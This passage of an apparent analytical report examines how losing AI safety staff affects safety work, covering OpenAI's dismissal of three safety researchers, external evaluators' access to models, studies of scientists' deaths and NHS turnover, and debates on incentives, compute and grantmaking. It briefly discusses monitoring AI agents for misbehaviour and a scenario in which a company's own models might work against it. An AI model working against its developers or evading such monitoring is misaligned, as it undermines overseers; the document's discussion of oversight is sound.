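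OpenAI says that the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprints a statement in which the company's research leaders described "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' own account. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR each of them had broken its policies more than once. OpenAI has not published what they did, so outsiders can't tell whether the firings were justified, whether the alleged violations were a pretext, or whether the violations were real but minor and OpenAI would have forgiven them in someone less troublesome.

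The three responded on 8 October with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, to keep models' reasoning readable, and to let its researchers talk openly with others in the field. They also asked for written rules on how staff may work with outside organisations. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that board members and top executives had known about their outside contacts. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations.

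### What has happened to the work since

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR, but it hasn't. Later in October, OpenAI announced a pilot in which people from METR and Redwood had worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, though METR said OpenAI had removed some findings from what METR could publish. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

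METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. It will have sample versions of the model from different points in training, records of what the model did, and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. For an earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, METR (2026) had access to the finished model, a version without its usual restrictions, and its raw chain of thought. OpenAI's lawyers and press staff had to approve what METR published. Formally, METR now has more access than it did when Korbak was its contact.

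METR can see much less at OpenAI than it asked to. OpenAI admits in its announcement that METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour. Altman had said on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic in giving evaluators the access that employees have. Anthropic's agreement gives METR's staff nearly that access, apart from some secrets such as the design of its models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the evaluators at OpenAI can't read the company's internal messages, can talk only to certain staff, and won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

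Korbak's departure does not fully explain the narrow terms, because the haggling started before he left. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, evaluators were already negotiating over small improvements in access. Glaese had also wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak might have won METR a little more, but when he argued for more access in the summer, OpenAI still allowed only a limited inquiry.

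Access also grew for reasons unrelated to the three. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary code signed by several companies. OpenAI was also under heavy public pressure after the Hugging Face attack. So the partnership could have lost a capable contact and still expanded, because the government and the public were putting more pressure on OpenAI than any one employee could.

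Research on monitoring has also continued. In November OpenAI reported that more capable models are harder to supervise. As with Superalignment's papers, most of that work probably began before the dismissals. Balesni's proposal for an agreement between companies is more fragile, because it depended on his contacts and on rivals trusting him. OpenAI's research leaders wrote that they agreed an industry-wide commitment was necessary, but they named nobody to pursue it.

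The evidence on silence is the weakest. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. He has no reason to understate their fear, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm it to a reporter. In another post, thezvi observed that people at OpenAI had not commented on the dismissals, but staff also keep quiet about colleagues' employment disputes out of ordinary caution or on legal advice. METR also declined to comment, and it has an obvious reason to be careful because it needs OpenAI's permission to do its work.

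The three say that nearly 400 OpenAI employees had signed the July letter on pacing, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. That number is a rough baseline for checking later whether staff have become less willing to speak up. If only 100 signed a similar letter in 2027, fear would be one explanation, but changed opinions or a weaker letter could also explain the drop. OpenAI could learn more from its own records by counting how many concerns staff raised each month before and after October, and how many staff asked permission to talk to outside researchers.

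### Why cases like these mislead

Reporters favour dramatic exits, which distorts the picture of both harm and exit rates. Famous cases probably exaggerate the harm an average departure does. The most harmful departures could also go unreported, since the loss of an unknown engineer might leave a fault that nobody notices for a year. All the famous cases except Google's happened at OpenAI, so they may reflect that company's habits more than the general effects of losing staff.

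A bigger difficulty is that departures and accidents may share a cause. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI put growth and fast development ahead of safety, that this made the Hugging Face attack predictable, and that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of trouble in the weeks before. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. If they are true, the same priorities could have driven safety staff away and left the agents poorly monitored. Departures and accidents would then rise together even if neither caused the other, and paying people more to stay would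 not have prevented the attack.

Comparing OpenAI with a rival that kept its safety leaders would help estimate what OpenAI would have done if Leike had stayed in 2024. Suppose, as an invented example, that OpenAI tested each new model for 60 days before its safety leaders left and for 10 days afterwards. If the rival also cut its testing, from 60 days to 20, competition would probably explain 40 days of OpenAI's cut, and the departures would explain at most about 10, rather than all 50. The comparison would work only if both companies published how long they test and were alike in other ways.

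It would be better still to study people who left for reasons unrelated to how their employer treated safety work, such as sudden illness or death. AI safety is too young and small a field to have many such cases.

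## What does losing key people do in science and in hospitals?

Researchers studying larger and older fields have found natural experiments, in which an unplanned event affects some people or organisations but not similar ones. A heart attack can remove a scientist from a laboratory for reasons unrelated to the laboratory's quality, whereas departures and accidents at OpenAI may share a cause.

### People against buildings

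*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared German and Austrian university science departments that lost scientists with those that lost buildings. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed scientists who were Jewish or whom it considered politically unreliable. Some departments had employed many of these scientists and others hardly any. In the Second World War, bombs destroyed some departments' laboratories and missed others.

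The dismissals and the bombing came years apart, and the number of people a department had lost did not determine where the bombs fell, so their effects can be separated. Suppose one department lost a fifth of its scientists, another lost a fifth of its building, and a third lost neither. Comparing how the first and third changed after the dismissals gives the effect of losing people. Comparing how the second and third changed after the bombing gives the effect of losing space and equipment. Using changes over time accounts for differences between the departments that already existed.

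Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varied) in the short run, while losing 10% of its physical capital reduced it by 0.05. If output followed a bell curve, a department in the middle would have dropped to about the 42nd percentile after losing the scientists and the 48th after losing the physical capital. Departments whose buildings were bombed recovered in the long run, but those that had lost scientists did not. Losing star scientists did the most damage.

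At face value, people mattered four times as much as buildings. That is close to the version of the staff-and-resources model in which losing 20% of staff reduces output by 16%. But the ratio probably doesn't hold for AI, because an AI safety experiment may need thousands of chips, while a mathematician in 1935 could work with a room, paper and a library. The difference in recovery also arose partly because money could rebuild a laboratory after the war, but many of the dismissed scientists had made careers abroad.

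Waldinger's figures also cover whole departments, so they include the papers the dismissed scientists would have written themselves. Researchers have to follow the remaining colleagues to find out whether a loss makes them less productive.

### When a star scientist dies

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied sudden deaths among leading American life scientists. They began with 10,349 scientists who stood out for their funding, citations, patents or prizes. Of these, 248 had died at 67 or younger while still active in research. The economists used obituaries to find the cause of each death and excluded 136 that colleagues could have anticipated and prepared for, which left 112 sudden deaths.

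They then used a yearly census of medical school staff to find the stars' coauthors, about 47 for each, which gave 5,267 pairs of star and coauthor. They compared these coauthors with similar scientists who had worked with a star who was still alive. They gave more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

After a star died, the coauthors' output fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group. When the economists left out papers written with the star, the decline was smaller but still present, so the coauthors' other work suffered too. The decline became statistically clear only three or four years after the death, and the coauthors' output never recovered. As a check, the economists assigned the comparison group invented dates for a star's death and found no effect.

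Across 47 coauthors, the 5 to 8% fall the study reports adds up to the output of between two and four average coauthors, on top of the loss of the star's own work. For someone with ten close colleagues, the same percentage fall would add up to less than one person's output. All the losses in this study are far smaller than the 60% each junior lost in the earlier invented example of a senior researcher with four juniors. However, the study covers established academics and leaves out the students and trainees a star supervised directly.

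Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors did worse mainly because they had lost a source of ideas. The fall was steepest, at 12%, among coauthors who worked on the topics closest to the star's, and it was larger when other scientists had cited the star heavily. The researchers also relied partly on eliminating other explanations. If the main loss had been the star's skilled labor, coauthors in the middle of a project with the star should have suffered most, but they did only slightly worse than the others. If it had been the star's patronage, coauthors of stars with links to government grant panels should have suffered more, and they didn't. The researchers could not rule out that stars had helped their coauthors with journal editors.

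The effect was strongest for people early in their careers and disappeared for those with about 25 years' experience. The economists also expected the death of an ordinary scientist to do less harm, which matters for AI safety because most people who leave a safety team are not its stars.

### Who takes up the work

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) later followed topics as well as people after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still doing research. The title comes from a remark attributed to the physicist Max Planck that new ideas win only when their opponents die. An algorithm that groups papers by content identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, and the study compared them with 31,142 subfields of similarly eminent scientists who lived. About half of the 452 had been ill for a long time,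 but the results held for sudden deaths too.

After a star died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so for every 100 papers that would otherwise have appeared, they published about 9 instead of 11, and everyone else published about 97 instead of 89. The measured increase in the total was 5.2%, which could be due to chance. These figures leave out the star's own papers, so a subfield could still have published less than it would have if the star had lived.

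Most of the extra papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. The number of their papers among the most cited 1% rose by 38%. The stars had rarely been in a position to keep these people out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on government grant panels and three had edited journals. More likely, outsiders didn't want to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own subfield, since more of them arrived when the star had been especially eminent.

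The newcomers did not publish more papers overall. They had moved from other topics, which lost some of their attention.

The 2008 study supports the argument that retention matters, while the 2019 study weakens it. In the first, a star scientist's colleagues never made up for the loss after the star died. In the second, other scientists took over the star's topic and often did influential work, and some of them might have stayed away if the star had lived. Both findings can be true because the first is about the star's colleagues and the second is about the topic. A company that relied on the star's old team would be hurt by the death and would benefit little from the newcomers' work. But after five years, the death might have little effect on how far the topic had advanced.

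### Nurses and doctors

Most people who leave a job are not stars, and most leave for reasons other than death. The best large study of whether ordinary turnover does harm comes from England's National Health Service (NHS). *Nurse and doctor turnover and patient outcomes in NHS acute trusts* (Moscelli, Mello and colleagues, 2024) covered all 148 general hospital trusts, the organisations that run the hospitals, from April 2010 to March 2019. Its data included about 236,000 nurses, 41,800 senior doctors and 8.1 million patients a year.

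The study compared months within the same hospital trust and year, which removes lasting differences between trusts, such as an old building or a large budget deficit. For example, it tested whether more of the patients admitted in March died within 30 days if more nurses than usual had left in February. It adjusted for the patients' age, sex and other illnesses, for the season and for the number of staff.

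In an average month, 2.35% of nurses left their hospital trust, or about 40 out of 1,685. After a month in which 20 more nurses than usual left, there were 35 extra deaths per 100,000 admissions, a 1.3% increase on the average death rate of 2.69%. When seven more senior doctors than usual left, there were 14 extra deaths per 100,000 admissions.

The figure for doctors is smaller because it covers seven people rather than 20. If every trust had a month like this, there would be roughly one extra death for every 12 extra nurses who left and one for every 11 extra senior doctors. These rates would be alarming if the departures caused the deaths.

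The nurses' departures may not have caused the extra deaths. A bad flu outbreak could both drive nurses out and kill patients, and the seasonal adjustment accounts for an ordinary winter but not for an unusually bad month. Deaths were 0.6 points lower in summer than in winter, 17 times the difference linked to nurses leaving, so even a small error in that adjustment would matter. But the link remained after the researchers allowed for the number of staff, so a shortage alone doesn't explain it. Lost teamwork and newcomers' unfamiliarity with the ward are plausible reasons. The link also nearly doubled when the researchers averaged nurse turnover over nine months, though it was no longer clear over 12.

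Moscelli and colleagues found no clear link for patients who came in for planned treatment. This is weak evidence against a causal effect, because only 0.47% of those patients died. A relative increase of 1.3% would add just 0.006 percentage points, too small an effect for even this study to detect.

BMJ Group's *Efforts to reduce staff turnover may improve patient care and hospital quality* (2024) reports that researchers concluded hospitals should prioritize retention. That is a sensible precaution, but the researchers did not test whether spending money on keeping nurses saves more lives than spending it on hiring extra ones.

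Smaller studies also find weak links. *Pediatric Intensive Care Nurse Staffing Measures and Patient Outcomes* (2025) looked at about 203,000 stays in 20 American children's intensive care units. In 2022, a unit with nurse turnover 10% above the median had an estimated 10 more complications per 10,000 patient-days than the usual 185. But complications did not rise steadily with turnover. Before adjustment, the units that lost 15% to 17.5% of their nurses in a year had the lowest share of patients with complications (7.7%), though this was almost the same as the average for all units.

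*Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (Hancock, Allen and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 studies of businesses in many industries. The correlation between turnover and profits was only −0.03, according to the trade magazine CFO, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means profits always fall as turnover rises. The correlation was −0.12 for quality and safety, which depend more directly on what employees do.

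A correlation of −0.12 is still small. If we split companies at the median on both measures and assume each measure follows a bell curve, about 54% of those with low turnover would have above-average quality and safety, compared with 46% of those with high turnover. Some of that gap may arise because people leave badly run companies. The correlation for managers, −0.08, was larger than the one for profits, so losing managers may do more harm than losing staff in general.

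### The Columbia accident

In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. The shuttle broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described how NASA had cut the shuttle programme's budget and workforce during the 1990s. It also found that the safety staff lacked independence because their funding came from the programme whose decisions they were supposed to check.

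During the flight, engineers worried about the wing asked for pictures of it, but managers did not obtain them. A larger or more experienced safety staff might have argued harder, but it would still have depended on the same managers. The Board wanted NASA to set up a separately funded technical authority and put headquarters in direct charge of the shuttle's safety staff. In the staff-and-resources model, these changes would raise the share of findings that management acts on.

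The Board's account is persuasive, but it covers one accident, and the Board's members knew how the flight had ended. Between the Challenger disaster in 1986 and Columbia's last flight, NASA flew 87 shuttle missions without losing a crew. Investigators would probably have found similar weaknesses after many of those missions if they had looked.

### How far the findings apply to AI

Life scientists and AI safety researchers both train for years before they can lead a project and rely on tacit knowledge. The finding most likely to hold in AI safety is therefore that losing an exceptional researcher does lasting harm to people working on the same problems. The size of the harm could easily differ. The stars' coauthors were mostly established academics, and many worked at other institutions. Members of a company's safety team share code, models and deadlines, so they may depend on each other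 more.

The hospital results probably understate how much one departure affects a safety team's work. Nurses have a standard qualification, and a nurse from another hospital already knows most of the job. NHS trusts keep operating even though, at the average monthly rate, they lose about 28% of their nurses a year, more than the 11 to 20% of staff that large AI companies seem to lose. But a safety team of 30 that has built its own tests can't hire people who already know how to run them.

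Studies of scientists' deaths may overstate the harm to AI safety as a whole when someone leaves a lab, because people who leave can still answer former colleagues' questions and work in the field. Jan Leike, for example, could continue alignment research at Anthropic after leaving OpenAI.

Newcomers may also find it harder to take over in AI safety. Azoulay and colleagues warned that insiders are more likely to take over from a star scientist in fields that need expensive equipment, and they left open whether their findings apply to research in companies. A biologist can apply for a grant to work on a dead scientist's topic, but an outsider who wants to study how OpenAI's unreleased models reason needs OpenAI's permission and a lot of computing power. Newcomers could more easily take over work on models that anyone can download.

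AI also changes faster than medicine. The stars' coauthors took three or four years to show a clear loss, and in that time an AI company may release a dozen models and abandon the methods it used to test the first. Losing a worker's knowledge matters less if it would soon have been out of date, but a post left empty for nine months does more damage if several models come out in the meantime.

The effect of losing key people would be harder to detect at AI companies than in hospitals, which can count deaths, because AI companies have no agreed measure of safety. The NHS study needed nine years of records on millions of patients to detect a 1.3% relative increase in deaths. If an AI company had 20 serious incidents a year and departures raised that number by 13%, ten times the increase in the NHS study, it would have two or three more incidents a year, too few to distinguish from chance.

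Hospitals and AI companies differ most in their incentives. A hospital wants its patients to survive and has to explain itself if they don't, so it tries to fill a nurse's post quickly. An AI company may earn money sooner if nobody is there to delay a release. It might leave a safety researcher's post empty or fill it with someone less stubborn, and the departure would then do more harm than a similar one in a hospital.

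## Do incentives and resources matter more than who stays?

The main argument against worrying about attrition is that a company in a hurry to release a model may do so even if the people who object still work there. Managers could overrule even a fully staffed, well-paid and content safety team whenever caution would mean losing revenue or the company's lead over a rival. Some of the staff would notice and leave, but persuading them to stay would not remove the commercial pressure that led to their departure.

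### The case that incentives decide

Competition can push companies into risks that none of them wants to take. Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, and each could spend two more months on testing. If both test, or neither does, each earns $10 billion next year. If only one tests, it earns $7 billion, and its rival, which gets to market first, earns $13 billion. Whatever the rival does, a company earns $3 billion more by skipping the tests. So both skip them, even though each would have earned the same $10 billion if both had tested.

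Now suppose one company's safety team persuades it to test its model. The model is safer, but the company loses $3 billion and the rival still releases an untested model. The team will probably find the next argument harder to win. In this example, a law requiring both companies to test would cost neither anything.

Joe Rogero makes the fullest written case of this kind in *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, which advises engineers never to work at a frontier AI company. Rogero argues that people who want to steer such a company from inside have to win an influential job, keep their own judgement, push the whole organisation against its economic interests, and survive the backlash long enough to make a difference. Rogero thinks safety-minded people have already tried this and "the incentives won". Rogero also argues that one cautious company wouldn't slow the field much,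 because the most reckless company sets the pace.

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* adds that an employer can order safety staff to do other work and fire those who refuse. *AI safety has 12 months left* argues that safety teams came to look like a cost because customers preferred the companies that moved fastest and disliked preachy models.

Anthropic's success appears to count against the commercial version of the argument. The company has promoted itself as safety-minded, and it went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press article. Five months earlier, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets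 directors weigh a public purpose against profit. If they did, the discount did not prevent the $1.5 trillion valuation. But customers may have chosen Anthropic because its models write good code, in which case its success is weak evidence of demand for caution.

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that reckless companies may reject even convincing safety research because other spending is more profitable. Cautious companies face the same incentives, but may turn down profitable contracts on safety grounds because their leaders' values partly protect them. The post's example is Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department. If that is right, incentives determine how much money a company loses by being cautious, and particular people decide whether to accept the loss. Who stays would then matter a great deal at the top of a company, even if it mattered little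 lower down.

Rogero also argues, more radically, that safety work inside these companies often helps them develop AI faster. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began as a way to make the models behave better, and it turned chatbots into products people would pay for. Engineers can also use tests of dangerous skills as targets for improving a model. If this speedup is large enough, safety work raises risk, and keeping the staff who do it would be harmful.

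The complaints that managers ignore safety staff and that safety staff speed up development are compatible, because managers could easily adopt the findings that improve a product and ignore those that delay it. Finding out how often they do this would require a list of every time safety staff asked for a delay and what happened. Rogero offers examples instead, and there are opposing examples, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering version of GPT-4o.

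### Ten people in a careless company

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks a few people could do some good even in a company with bad priorities. In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), he imagines a company in a great hurry that talks about AI risk now and then. Ten of its employees take seriously the possibility that its own models might work against it, but the company as a whole doesn't.

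People at this company can mostly start projects without asking permission, as at many start-ups, but the ten have little political capital. They can continue only while tolerating them is easier for the company than firing them. Their safety measures therefore have to use few resources and not interfere with other people's work, because managers will reverse anything that makes a colleague's job harder. The ten can still do complicated work if they handle the complications themselves.

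Within those limits, Shlegeris thinks the ten could collect evidence of danger to persuade colleagues, put some safety measures in place, and research how to make later models trustworthy. Outsiders could help by designing methods that suit a small budget, and far more people worry about these risks outside such a company than inside it. But somebody inside has to use those methods, so without the ten, much of the outsiders' work would be wasted. Shlegeris claims only that ten people are "much better than zero", not that they would make the company safe.

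Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that "approximately zero useful things" can be done without affecting everyone else's work. Suppose the ten want to record everything the company's AI agents do. An engineer has to add the recording to a system that already works, another team has to give up storage space, and a lawyer has to check whether the records contain customers' data. Any of them can refuse or take three months to answer.

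Shah allowed one exception. He thought the ten could probably check afterwards what AI systems had done inside the company, especially if their analysis was useful to the company for other reasons. His objection therefore rules out many of the measures on Shlegeris's list, but not all of them.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, agreed with Shah and thought Shlegeris had far overestimated such people's influence and resources. Engineers in a hurry move on as soon as something works. Anyone who wants to change it later has to offer them a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

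Another participant suspected that Shah was generalising from Google, whose systems are unusually complicated. Shah accepted that this was possible, but he was willing to bet that more employees at OpenAI and Anthropic would agree than disagree that information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people. Nobody has surveyed them, and the exchange rests on the participants' experience of a few companies.

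Shah also doubted that ten safety researchers chosen at random would accomplish much, though he could imagine a carefully chosen ten doing so. Another participant conceded that some of the ten would need more political skill than most people in AI safety have. This matters for retention because, if only two of the ten can persuade a reluctant engineering manager, losing one of them could do more harm than losing three of the others.

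### What share of the computing power?

The critics also disagreed with Shlegeris about computing power. He imagined ten people among 1,000 researchers, or 1% of the research staff, having 3% of the company's computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, his colleague at Redwood, had argued for the higher figure because other employees would often see value in the group's requests. For example, a company has several reasons to monitor how its own staff use its models.

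Shah also started from 1% but went down to about 0.3%. He argued that safety teams need less computing power than teams that train more capable models, and that the company gets less out of safety work. The last column of the table uses a hypothetical company that spends $10 billion a year on computing.

| Estimate | Share for the ten | Each person's share compared with another researcher's | Cost per year |
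|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris and Greenblatt | 3% | 3.1 times as much | $300 million |
| In proportion to headcount | 1% | the same | $100 million |
| Shah | 0.3% | 0.3 times as much | $30 million |

Hatfield-Dodds doubted that a rushed company would take this much from work it cared about and give it to work it didn't. He thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team and then withheld.

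In the model where staff and resources partly substitute for each other, a cut from 3% to 0.3% reduces the group's output by 68%, the same loss as if nine of the ten people had resigned. In the model without substitution, the cut does no harm if 0.3% is enough to keep ten people busy. Shah's view is closer to the second model, since he thought useful safety work was possible with 0.3%.

Even $30 million is a lot for outside researchers. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, gave Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025 (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). A grant has to cover salaries and rent as well as computing, so ten insiders on Shah's pessimistic estimate could have more computing power than one of the best-funded outside groups.

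The closest thing to a real figure is Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of July 2026. Shlegeris's figure was a share of all computing, including what a company uses to serve customers. If research took up half of Anthropic's computing, safety's share of the total would be 3%, the same as he imagined for the ten safety staff at his hypothetical company. But Anthropic has many more than ten safety staff and takes safety more seriously than that company does, so 3% looks high for a careless company.

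### Where one more person matters

Shlegeris usually advises safety staff to stay at a company that has very few of them, though his advice depends on their skills. He doesn't apply this to Anthropic, because many people there would try to introduce reasonable safety measures anyway, so one more adds much less. He thinks joining Anthropic may still make sense for someone whose research other companies could use.

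In the simple model of staff and resources, an extra person adds as much to a big team as to a small one, as long as both teams have the same computing power per person and equally receptive managers. So Shlegeris's point also requires assuming that teams do the most valuable things first. For example, the first safety researcher at a company might persuade it to test for dangerous skills at all, while the 120th might improve one of the tests.

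Suppose each person proposes measures that would remove 2% of the remaining avoidable risk, and management accepts some fraction of the proposals. If a cautious company has 119 safety staff, as many as Glass.ai found at Anthropic, and accepts 90% of their proposals, a 120th person would remove about 0.21% of the original avoidable risk. The table gives the figure for an eleventh person at a careless company.

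| Share of proposals the careless company accepts | Risk the eleventh person removes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 points |
| 20% | 0.38 points |
| 10% | 0.20 points |
| 5% | 0.10 points |

On these assumptions, the extra person does more good at the careless company if it accepts more than about a tenth of what safety staff propose. The threshold is lower if the careless company also has more risk to remove. Shlegeris and his critics may disagree about which row of the table is realistic. Teams as small as he has in mind exist. For example, xAI reported only four safety staff in 2025.

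The bottleneck may therefore differ by company. If managers would accept low-cost safety measures but hardly anyone is there to propose them, the company needs more safety staff. If managers reject nearly everything, the safety staff lack authority, and new hires will be as frustrated as the existing ones. At a company with more than 100 safety staff and receptive managers, another million dollars might do the most good if spent on computing time. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these situations a company is in, because companies don't publish how many proposals their safety staff make or how many of them are accepted.

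### Money that waits for people

Charities and independent researchers depend on grants. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time workers worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. They directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and Hazell expected more than $1 billion in 2026, or at least $17 million to $33 million per full-time grantmaker. Hazell made the headcount estimate in 20 minutes and had low confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs raises it to between 70 and 90.

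In two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw seemingly fundable proposals wait too long or fail because nobody had time to assess them. Luke Muehlhauser, who works there, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. If Coefficient hires one fewer person, that money usually goes unspent for another year. Coefficient expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants from its main funder in 2026, and it often hired fewer people than it wanted.

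If Muehlhauser is right, one more grantmaker would let Coefficient put another $30 million to use, but $30 million more in funding would do little at the moment. People would then be the bottleneck even in grantmaking, where money is supposed to be the scarce resource. A vacancy only delays the grants, but a year is a long delay when AI is changing this fast.

When Muehlhauser advertised jobs, readers objected. The writer Scott Alexander said he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. He sometimes assesses grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people to investigate for a month or two and then distributes millions of dollars. Alexander asked why Coefficient couldn't use the same method if it works. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations want money from other funders, some could use more money but not well enough to beat the alternatives,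 and some are waiting for Coefficient's staff to get to them. Another reader noted that Coefficient had already funded nearly all of Alexander's five.

Marcus Abramovitch projected that 1,400 people now work in AI safety and assumed there are 50 grantmakers, or one for every 28 workers. If the average organisation has ten employees, each grantmaker covers about three organisations, and many of the workers are employed by companies or governments and need no grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the ratio leaves out people who would enter the field if someone funded them. Abramovitch was unconvinced and argued that if money is plentiful and projects are scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects instead.

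The answer depends on how grantmakers spend their time. Renewing a grant to an established group can be quick. Muehlhauser wants new staff mainly to identify missing organisations, find founders for them, and help them get started, which takes far more time per dollar. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at the same funder when it was called Open Philanthropy, had earlier reported being short of grantmakers but also surprised at how few excellent projects were ready for funding. That scarcity of projects supports Muehlhauser's plan to create more, but it also suggests that hiring more people to read applications would achieve little.

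Coefficient could also move money faster by investigating each grant less, as a reader called Buhl suggested. Hazell thought funders were already less thorough than a year before. The shortage therefore comes partly from the standards funders choose, just as research employers contribute to their own shortage of staff by rejecting most applicants.

Grantmaking, like research, is short of experienced people to supervise newcomers. Muehlhauser said that people straight out of university had done well as grantmakers, but that Coefficient can take on only so many of them without more experienced managers. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* notes that the field has no well-developed route for training them. Still, Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. A lack of money can also still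 hold back a particular project. Coefficient probably provides well over half of AI safety's charitable funding, so a group it won't fund has few other funders to approach.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's November listing created far more wealth than AI safety charities could absorb. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which KSL valued at $112 billion at the offer price. The company also set aside 5% of its shares for the Public Benefit Fund. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays TechCrunch's estimate that the fund is worth about $80 billion, employees' pledges about $23 billion and the company's matching gifts about $53 billion.

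Little of this money seems to have reached AI safety yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, although Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions* reported that the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion worth in February 2026. The Public Benefit Fund's first announced commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers. Donors may prefer global health or animal welfare to AI safety. Some will also put shares into accounts that give them the tax benefit immediately but let them choose a charity years later.

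Estimates of the yearly flow are even rougher. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that new giving could reach about $40 billion a year if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public and donors spent 10% of the money annually. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would need about 130 more grantmakers, each handling $30 million a year, to distribute the extra $4 billion. That is at least twice as many as Hazell counted. If each handled $100 million, which Muehlhauser thought plausible, the field would need 40 more. So the listing will probably make grantmakers scarcer relative to money.

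It also ties outside scrutiny of AI companies to their share prices, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. If AI shares halved, outside groups would lose funding just as the companies came under more pressure to cut costs and release products early. Even large donations to outside groups can't directly buy a safety team inside OpenAI more computing power or a vote on when the company releases a model.

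### Incentives that work through people

Incentives and departures overlap as explanations, because companies' incentives affect who joins, who leaves and what those who stay are willing to say. Anthropic seems aware of this. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried about AI workers putting money before the mission, and that the company asks job candidates what they would do if its shares became worthless.

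Shares give safety staff a personal financial interest in the decisions they are supposed to question. Someone who owns $5 million in shares loses $100,000 if a delayed release lowers the price by 2%. Giving the shares to charity doesn't remove the conflict, because the charities the donor chose then lose the money. A 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce the value of the founders' pledge by about $1.1 billion, more than Coefficient expected to spend on AI in all of 2026. A founder who cares only about doing good could see that as a reason to release a model on time.

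Rogero and Shlegeris agree that competition makes companies careless. If a company kept its safety staff but its incentives stayed the same, Rogero would expect it to make much the same decisions as before, while Shlegeris would expect a few cheap improvements. Both could be right, because the pressure to reject a safety measure depends on its cost. Managers who won't postpone a release worth billions may still let someone check what the company's AI agents did last week.

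Suppose managers used to act on half of a safety team's findings, and competition reduces this to a quarter. In the model with partial substitution, the team's useful output falls by 50% before anyone resigns. If 30% of the team then leave in frustration, output falls by another 8 points, to 42% of its original level. Incentives caused most of this loss, both directly and by driving people out. But if a new law or a new chief executive later gets managers to act on half the findings again, output recovers only to 84%, because the people who left are still gone. Keeping them would have raised output by 8 points before that change and 16 points after it.

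## Is a departure a loss to safety or only to one employer?

Those 8 or 16 points are a loss to one company. If the people who left now do similar work for a rival or an external evaluator, AI safety as a whole may have lost much less, or even gained. The net effect depends on where they went and on how their old employer behaves without them.

### Exit and voice

People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave or stay and complain. In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman called these choices exit and voice. Exit is supposed to push a badly run company to improve because it loses customers. But in *Exit voice loyalty* (1994), a reprinted extract, Hirschman described cases in which voice was "fatally weakened" because the people who cared most about quality had left.

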